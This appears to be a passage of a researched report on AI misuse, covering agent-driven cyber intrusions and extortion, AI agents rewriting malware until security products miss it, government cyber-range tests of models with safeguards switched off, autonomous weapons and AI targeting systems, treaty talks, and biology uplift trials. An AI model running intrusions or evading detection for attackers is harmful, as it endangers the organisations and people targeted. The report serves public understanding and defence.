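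Outside researchers could check little of Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses it came from, and did not name the victims. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report contained bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues known attacks, lists the group as having a "likely China nexus", but its entry appears to be based on Anthropic's account.

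These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentage and to treat the attribution as one company's judgement. They cast less doubt on the claim that agents can do this kind of work, because later cases and tests have made it much more plausible.

### Extortion and espionage since then

People were more closely involved in an earlier case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025. A criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid, in some cases more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take and how much to demand. No published figure shows how much the victims paid.

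The best-documented case of 2026 is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links it to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments consider part of Russian intelligence. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

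The evidence for this case is stronger than for the 2025 campaign. Microsoft had already published its own account of one of the methods, an attack on hotel guests through the hotels' wireless networks. Anthropic also released technical traces that other defenders can compare with their own records.

The operators used AI to keep their malicious software hidden. Security products recognise known malware, so spies normally have to spend time and money building new tools once defenders have identified the old ones. In this operation, agents checked whether security products had started to detect the malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. If that works reliably, recognising known malware will hinder attackers much less. Anthropic writes that attackers can outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory".

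Criminals have also become faster. Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. In one case, intruders went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours. In another, they used a single stolen login token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Some affiliates also stole their victims' access keys for AI services and used them to run further attacks. The victims paid for the AI, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer, which makes it harder for a provider to find the right account to ban.

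CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's findings as showing that state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. Some of the cases fit that summary. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations were undergraduates. But the two students were studying computing, and Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show what a typical attacker can do.

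A separate analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that the company banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A ban doesn't mean that a break-in succeeded, and the count leaves out everyone who used another company's model or ran an open-weight one. Still, the bans are more than enough to make it certain that people attempt break-ins with AI.

### Tests on simulated networks

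The clearest evidence on how fast AI agents are improving comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break through step by step. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that models took eight months to go from a first success on a small, weakly defended network to repeated success on AISI's hardest.

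| Results from 2026 | Network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | First success by any model |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes |
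| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

The networks also became harder to break into. In the earlier ones, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that for Zero Energy they tried to build a secure company network and left no deliberate way in. The models found routes the designers had not intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be far above the rates from May.

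Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

The lack of defenders matters because a model can fail without consequence and try again. A model with a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In a well-defended company, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm, and staff could then lock accounts or disconnect machines before the attacker made ten attempts. AISI notes that its earlier ranges also had no defensive software and no penalty for triggering alerts. The tests therefore measure whether a model can find and follow a route through a network, but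 not whether it can do so unnoticed.

For many small organisations, however, the test may be more realistic than it sounds. A dentist's office or a village school has nobody watching its network at night, and its systems are probably less secure than Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

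Safeguards on closed models can delay misuse only until open-weight models have the same abilities. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in its cyber tests, and it has since measured a smaller gap. If the lag were still six months, criminals could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, with no safeguards, by the middle of 2027. This date is a rough guess, because AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

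### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The skill that lets an AI agent break into a network can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In October 2026, PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, became the subject of the largest public test of this.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but could not see how to exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, worked out how to turn them into an attack that would let a stranger run code on a web server. The two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the foundation released fixes on 21 October.

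Attackers had started before then, on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The security company CrowdSec counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attacks in the first five days, 17 of which it had blocked before the flaws were public (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

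The following week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract intruders. The other reports do not support the claim, in a headline on Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), that the exploit "ravages servers".

On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a further flaw had reopened the PHP2Shell attack route. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction, which suggests that mass break-ins had not followed.

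Researchers who meant no harm were the first to build a working attack, and they kept it private, which shows how AI can help defenders. By luck, the flaws were also very hard to exploit, and CrowdSec found that no public version of the attack worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. There were no known break-ins, but some Japanese banks went offline because of the scare.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

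Software makers are fixing flaws at a record rate. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large companies now fix hundreds in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but also warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks.

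The optimistic argument is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and its maker can search for them before releasing it. Suppose a program has N flaws, defenders find and fix each one with probability d, and an attacker finds each one with probability a. If these are all independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is:

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

In an invented example, a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is 99% if defenders fix nothing and 39% if they have a 90% chance of fixing each flaw. If AI then doubles the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 10%, the overall chance rises to 63%, and defenders have to raise their chance of fixing each one to 95% to bring it back to 39%. Defenders can therefore fix an impressive number of flaws and still leave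 an attacker with a good chance of finding one they missed.

Assuming that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is probably too pessimistic. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who search first will remove the ones that attackers would have found. Early access to the best models is therefore valuable to defenders. In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, and the attackers had used weaker ones.

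The main argument on the other side is that a fix protects nobody until people install it, and many servers run outdated versions of PHP. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A hospital, for example, cannot let an agent change its systems overnight without testing the changes and getting permission, because a mistake could stop treatment, whereas an attacker can accept an agent that breaks things.

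Many intruders do not need a new flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or similar credentials. In Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC says none of the weaknesses behind the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks are new. It attributes the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such attack reportedly compromised the European Commission. Better code will not stop an intruder who has a valid password, but passkeys and limits on what each account can access would help.

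In September and again in early November, NCSC officials had seen no increase in attacks to match the surge in fixes. On 24 November, the agency reported the "marked rise" since September. It gave no numbers, and attacks that use AI could rise without a rise in attacks overall if some criminals have only switched tools. Cybercrime losses don't show whether attacks overall have risen either, because most of the losses come from fraud.

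I think AI currently favours attackers against organisations that are slow to install fixes or careless with passwords. It may favour defenders when software makers can search their products for flaws before attackers do and update them automatically. We could test this by comparing the number of confirmed break-ins over time at similar organisations that install fixes at different speeds. If break-ins rise mainly at the slow ones, faster updates could remove much of the attackers' advantage. An equal rise at the fast ones would mean that attackers are using AI to find ways in that updates don't close.

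## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

Armies often announce their use of AI and usually consider it lawful, unlike fraudsters and intruders, who hide theirs. A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles. The evidence that newer ones have selected people to kill is much weaker. Reporters have linked far more deaths to AI systems that only suggest targets and leave the decision to an officer. In November 2026, states agreed to keep working on international rules for autonomous weapons but did not settle whether the rules will be binding.

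### From detection to strike

An attack on a moving target has four steps. First, a camera, heat sensor or radar detects an object against its background. Software then classifies the object by comparing it with a stored "target profile", such as the shape, heat pattern or speed of a type of military vehicle. Next, the software tracks the object so that the weapon can aim at where the object is heading. Finally, the weapon strikes, either by firing or by flying into the target and exploding. If the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in the second step, the later steps will be directed at the bus.

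A person can intervene at three points. Before launch, they can set the area, time limit and types of target. After the weapon has found and classified an object, they can approve or reject it as a target. During the final approach, they may still be able to call off the attack.

A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can attack without a person choosing the target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the person who activates such a weapon therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or homes in on a target that a person has already chosen, does not count. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. A landmine is a crude example, because it explodes when it senses pressure, without anyone choosing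 the victim.

Governments have been working on a similar definition in a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand.

On 4 September 2026, the chair explained the definition the group was about to adopt, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair said it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon falls under the definition if soldiers tell it to look for any object in a category, such as tanks, because the weapon then chooses the targets. Soldiers who identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it have chosen the targets themselves.

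### Why jamming pushed drones towards autonomy

A pilot steers most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer breaks that link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so the strength of the jammer's signal at the drone, relative to the pilot's, is:

(Pj / Pp) × (dp / dj)²

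Pj and Pp are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and dj and dp are their distances from the drone. Suppose the jammer and the transmitter are equally powerful, the pilot is 10 km away and the jammer is next to the target. The jammer's signal is then about 100 times as strong as the pilot's when the drone is 1 km from the target, and about 10,000 times as strong at 100 metres. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last few seconds, when steering matters most. Diving towards the ground makes this worse, because hills and buildings obstruct the pilot's signal.

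Watling and Reynolds (2023), in *Meatgrinder*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month early in the war, many of them to jamming and other electronic warfare.

Both sides responded by automating the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then stores what the target looks like, finds it again in each new video frame and steers towards it. The software needs only a cheap camera and a small computer, with no radio signal.

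Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are rough figures from the field, not results from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would be worth paying for. At the middle of each range and a hypothetical price of $500 per drone, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones without the software and about $670 with it. An army could spend another $2,000 on every drone before the cost advantage disappeared.

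Russia and Ukraine also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so radio jammers cannot block them. But it adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag. Each drone also still needs a pilot, which gives armies a second reason to automate. If drones found their own targets, one soldier could launch many at once.

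A weapon that homes in on a target a person has chosen needs little new engineering to choose targets itself. It can use the same camera and computer, with added software that recognises a tank or a soldier without anyone marking it first.

### What the evidence shows, case by case

The most famous case is from Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that the Tripoli government's forces had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon with a "fire, forget and find" capability, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

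News stories called this the first killing by an autonomous robot, which goes well beyond the panel's evidence. The panel's report doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or any particular attack in which the drone chose the target. The panel may have inferred the autonomy from the manufacturer STM's marketing. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. If he is right, the Kargu-2 does not meet the definition. If the panel is right about what the drone can do, it meets the capability test that the UN group has since adopted, even if pilots flew every drone in Libya manually.

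Researchers, manufacturers and soldiers have all described Ukraine's homing drones, so their use is beyond serious doubt. But they fall outside both definitions because a pilot picks the target. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, a drone might lose its target behind a tree and then lock on to a similar vehicle. Nobody chose that vehicle, although the drone's makers would probably call the switch a tracking error.

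The company behind the Ukrainian drone Saker Scout said that its drones had carried out some attacks on their own (Hambling, 2023, *Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight*). That would meet the definition, but the company has a reason to exaggerate because it sells the drones, and it provided no footage or dates that outsiders could check. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U drone can search for targets and select them with AI. The service had examined the hardware, so its account is good evidence that Russia was trying to build such a weapon. The account is weaker evidence that the drone works as intended, and it comes from Russia's enemy.

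The evidence from Sudan is even weaker. Both sides in the civil war use long-range attack drones, which have repeatedly struck cities far from the front, including Port Sudan in May 2025. A drone that flies to programmed coordinates navigates on its own, but a person has chosen where it will strike. Claims that autonomous weapons have been used in Sudan often don't make this distinction clear.

The clearest case is from the Middle East. In January 2024, CNN reported that an American destroyer in the Red Sea had used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, about a mile from the ship. Phalanx can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, and the ICRC counts this type of gun as an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, designed decades ago, also qualifies because it circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar that switches on. *New Scientist*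 reported that Israel used an AI-guided swarm of drones to find and attack militants in Gaza in May 2021, but the reports do not establish that the drones decided whom to strike.

| Weapon | Strength of the evidence | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun, Red Sea | Strong | Yes, against missiles |
| Harpy, Israel | Strong on what it can do | Yes, against radars |
| Homing drones, Ukraine | Strong | No, a pilot picks the target |
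| Kargu-2, Libya | One UN report, which the maker disputes | Disputed |
| Saker Scout, Ukraine | A statement by the maker | Yes, if the statement is true |
| V2U, Russia | An analysis by enemy intelligence | Probably, if it works |
| Attack drones, Sudan | Strong on their use, weak on autonomy | Not on present evidence |

Autonomous weapons have certainly been used in war already, if shooting down missiles counts. Landmines have attacked people and crewed vehicles on their own for more than a century. A weapon that uses AI has probably done so too, but no public evidence proves it. Proof may never come, because a drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person approved the attack.

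### Systems that propose targets to people

Some military AI detects and classifies possible targets, then produces a list of them. Soldiers call these decision support systems. They fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because an officer approves each strike, but that approval may be a weak check.

Yuval Abraham (2024) described the best-known example in *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Lavender system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from manually checking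 a sample that about 10% of the people marked were wrongly marked.

At that pace, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate held for the whole list, roughly 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Israel may not have attacked all of them, but a 20-second check of each target's sex would have caught few of the mistakes. The officers said the army also accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. That limit, which people set, probably affected the number of civilian deaths more than any software error did.

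Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. The six officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the software. Still, the officers' accounts agreed in detail, and the military confirmed that a system of some kind exists. The dispute is mainly about how much the analysts relied on it.

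The United States uses Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. The software company Palantir now supplies the main system, which combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps staff find and prioritise targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each decision, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

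One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

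Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts can all be true. If a database still listed the school as a military site, software could have processed the entry as designed and an officer could have approved the target in good faith. A slower, manual process might have made the same mistake, as armies have bombed the wrong building because their maps were old. AI would then have contributed by raising the number of strikes beyond what staff could check. To settle the question, investigators would need to know how old the images were, whether a person or the software first proposed the target, and how long the last reviewer looked at it.

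### Whether a state's use is misuse

Counting every deliberate strike as misuse, even a lawful one, is a convention for sorting cases, not for assigning blame. It includes a ship's gun destroying a missile, which hurts nobody and is hardly misuse. At Minab, officers intended the strike but, as far as anyone has shown, not the deaths of schoolchildren, so the case is part misuse and part accident. Counting only unlawful attacks would require court rulings, which are rare and come years after the attack.

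Armed forces make a serious case for autonomous weapons, and the least disputed part of it is speed. A missile that appears 3 km from a ship and flies at 300 metres per second hits it in ten seconds, which is too little time for the crew to discuss a response. Autonomous weapons can also replace soldiers in the most dangerous places, and they keep working when the enemy jams the radio.

The claim that autonomous weapons are more precise is harder to judge. Russia argued in September 2026 that they have big advantages and can reduce the harm that worries humanitarian lawyers, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and it may recognise a type of tank better than a tired soldier does. But nobody has published a comparison of how often machines and soldiers make mistakes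 in the same conditions. Fewer mistakes per attack would not guarantee fewer victims, because there could be more attacks. If AI halves the error rate and triples the number of attacks, the number of mistaken attacks rises by half.

The humanitarian case starts from the law of war. An attacker must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions. These judgements depend on what is happening at the time. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what it will attack or when. The ICRC argues that they must therefore judge in advance every strike it could make in the area and period in which it is active. They can do this only if tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

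To see why the limits matter, suppose a weapon scans a road for tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. If 1,000 civilian vehicles pass while it is active, and the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If its commander confines it to a time and place where only 100 pass, the chance falls to 9.5%. Where none pass, such as on an empty stretch of sea, the chance is zero even if the software is poor. Making the software ten times as accurate would also reduce the chance to 9.5% with all 1,000 vehicles passing.

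Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC is worried because these constraints are loosening. A warship is a military object by its nature and looks like one, but a school or a lorry becomes a military target only through how people are using it, which a profile of its shape can't capture. Attacks on people are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains legal protection within seconds.

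Because the law of war binds people, it may be unclear who is responsible when one of these weapons makes a mistake. A commander can say that the weapon chose the target, and the programmer can say that the commander decided where to use it. States formally agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but it would still be difficult to prove what a commander should have foreseen about the software.

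On balance, the military case for autonomous weapons is strong for defending ships and bases against missiles and weak for hunting people in towns. Both sides of the debate could accept that, and the Red Cross has based its proposal on a similar distinction.

### What the Red Cross proposes

Since 2015, the ICRC has urged states to set international limits on autonomous weapons. Its briefing for governments describes its current two-tier proposal as widely supported (ICRC, 2026). The first tier would prohibit outright any autonomous weapon whose behaviour its users cannot sufficiently understand or foresee, for example because it keeps learning after activation. The same ban would cover any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people directly.

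The second tier would restrict all other autonomous weapons. States would have to limit each operation's target types, area, duration and scale, and keep the weapons away from civilians. A human supervisor would have to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Under these rules, a navy could keep its Phalanx guns, and Ukraine could keep its homing drones, which the rules do not cover. A drone that searched a street for armed men would be illegal. The proposal leaves out systems that advise people, such as Lavender and Maven, so even a completely successful treaty along these lines might not prevent another Minab.

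The ICRC points out that states have banned weapons before they came into wide use, as they did with blinding lasers in a 1995 protocol. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because many armies already have some and others badly want them, whereas few generals thought they needed blinding lasers.

### Twelve years of talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India, and regulates each kind of weapon in a separate protocol. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal.

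In October 2023, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). That November, the parties gave their expert group the more modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This wording left open whether the elements would end up in a treaty, a political declaration or nothing.

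The group met formally for 30 days over three years. In March 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned that technology would overtake the talks if states waited (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

The group had to weaken the text to get it adopted. The UNODA page for the meeting, kept by the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. In the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed some of the omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had covered both. These omissions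 are serious for weapons that run on software, because an update can substantially change a weapon after it has passed its legal review.

The agreed text keeps a definition, some prohibitions and a requirement of human judgement and control. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, stated for the record that this requirement does not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The statements that delegations made that month show how far apart they were:

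| Position in September 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding instrument or a new protocol now | Austria, Panama, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Open to negotiations, but willing to accept another mandate | France |
| Continue by consensus, with no commitment to binding rules | China, India, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| See no need for new rules, or oppose a binding instrument | Russia, Türkiye |

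The states in the third row wanted different things. China supported the continuous development of rules within the convention. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States wanted to spell out how existing law applies and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

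By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate one on the basis of the group's text. Sixty-six of them were parties to the convention, just over half of its members.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met again in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' count of states in favour of a binding instrument had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

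*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the group Lex International, openly criticizes the result, and much of the drafting took place behind closed doors. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and nobody seemed able to explain the term.

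At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a commitment to make the instrument binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 a.m. the text contained neither.

The conference decided, as Løvold quotes it, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have two more years to do so. A later meeting will decide whether the result becomes a binding protocol, and any state can again block it there.

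Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, confirms that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The experts' new task goes slightly further than the old one, because they now have to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. The American delegation had already used the word "elaborate" in September to describe the work ahead. Løvold blames two countries in his headline, but he documents Russia's objections in much more detail than America's.

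States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did with landmines. When the convention restricted anti-personnel mines in 1996 but did not ban them, a group of governments negotiated a separate treaty banning them completely and signed it in 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian invasion. For a related reason, South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned in September against moving the talks. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the countries most likely to build these weapons, though it might make the weapons less acceptable.

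Three days after the conference, the Red Cross president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Russia, as a permanent member, has a veto there too.

### Why software is hard to verify

A ban would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles or measure traces of a nerve agent, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack may have the same body, camera and computer as one that does not, and differ only in a setting. An army could show inspectors the first version and switch thousands of drones to the second within minutes.

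Inspecting the software would be of limited use. States treat their weapons' code as secret, and Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the agreed text should require anyone to share source code or training data. Even with full access, inspectors could not be sure that a weapon would later run the code they had read. The definition is also a problem because it depends on what a system can do, and a single software update could make almost any drone with a good camera and processor meet it.

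*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed checking individual attacks instead. For each strike, an army would store the video and the operator's commands, and give an international body only a digital fingerprint of the file, like those in C2PA records. If someone later challenged the strike, the army would hand over the file for the body to check against the fingerprint. The army could keep its other records secret but could not alter this one undetected after a scandal.

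The method would not catch an army that forged the record before computing the fingerprint, or that never logged the strike. It would work best for states that want to prove their good faith, which are not the main worry. It would have been useful after Minab, where the open questions are who approved what, and when.

Rules about targets and places, like those in the second tier of the Red Cross proposal, would be easier to enforce than a general duty of human control because violations are easier to see. Outsiders can often tell whether a weapon stands on a ship or roams over a city, and whether it hits radars or people. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such lasers widely. But armies lost little by giving them up, while an army that gives up autonomous drones may lose to an enemy that has kept them.

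## Biological weapons, a less likely and graver misuse

No known biological attack has depended on AI, whereas phishing and fraud happen every day. Yet developers guard against biological misuse more heavily than any other kind, because an epidemic could kill huge numbers of people and nobody can recall a virus once it is released. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model. In the best experiment so far, AI models from 2025 gave novices little or no help in the laboratory. Newer models are more capable, and their developers are less sure that these models are safe. A treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors.

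### Why knowledge is not enough

An attacker needs the intent to kill, knowledge of what to do, the right materials, and enough laboratory skill to make the instructions work. A chatbot mainly supplies the knowledge. Much of the laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by watching and practising and find it hard to put into words.

Two attacks from before modern AI show how much the other barriers matter. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a government scientist, who already had the materials, the equipment and decades of practice.

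GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* turns this idea into a model with six parameters, one for each stage or condition of an attack. In a simpler version with invented numbers, a determined attacker has a 20% chance of finding the right knowledge, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of making everything work in the laboratory. The chance of passing all three stages is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. An AI system that supplied perfect knowledge would raise this to 0.5%. If it also doubled the chance of success in the laboratory, the total would be 1%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI can teach practical skill, which researchers can only find out by testing people in a laboratory.

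### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers split them at random into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

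The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions:

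| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

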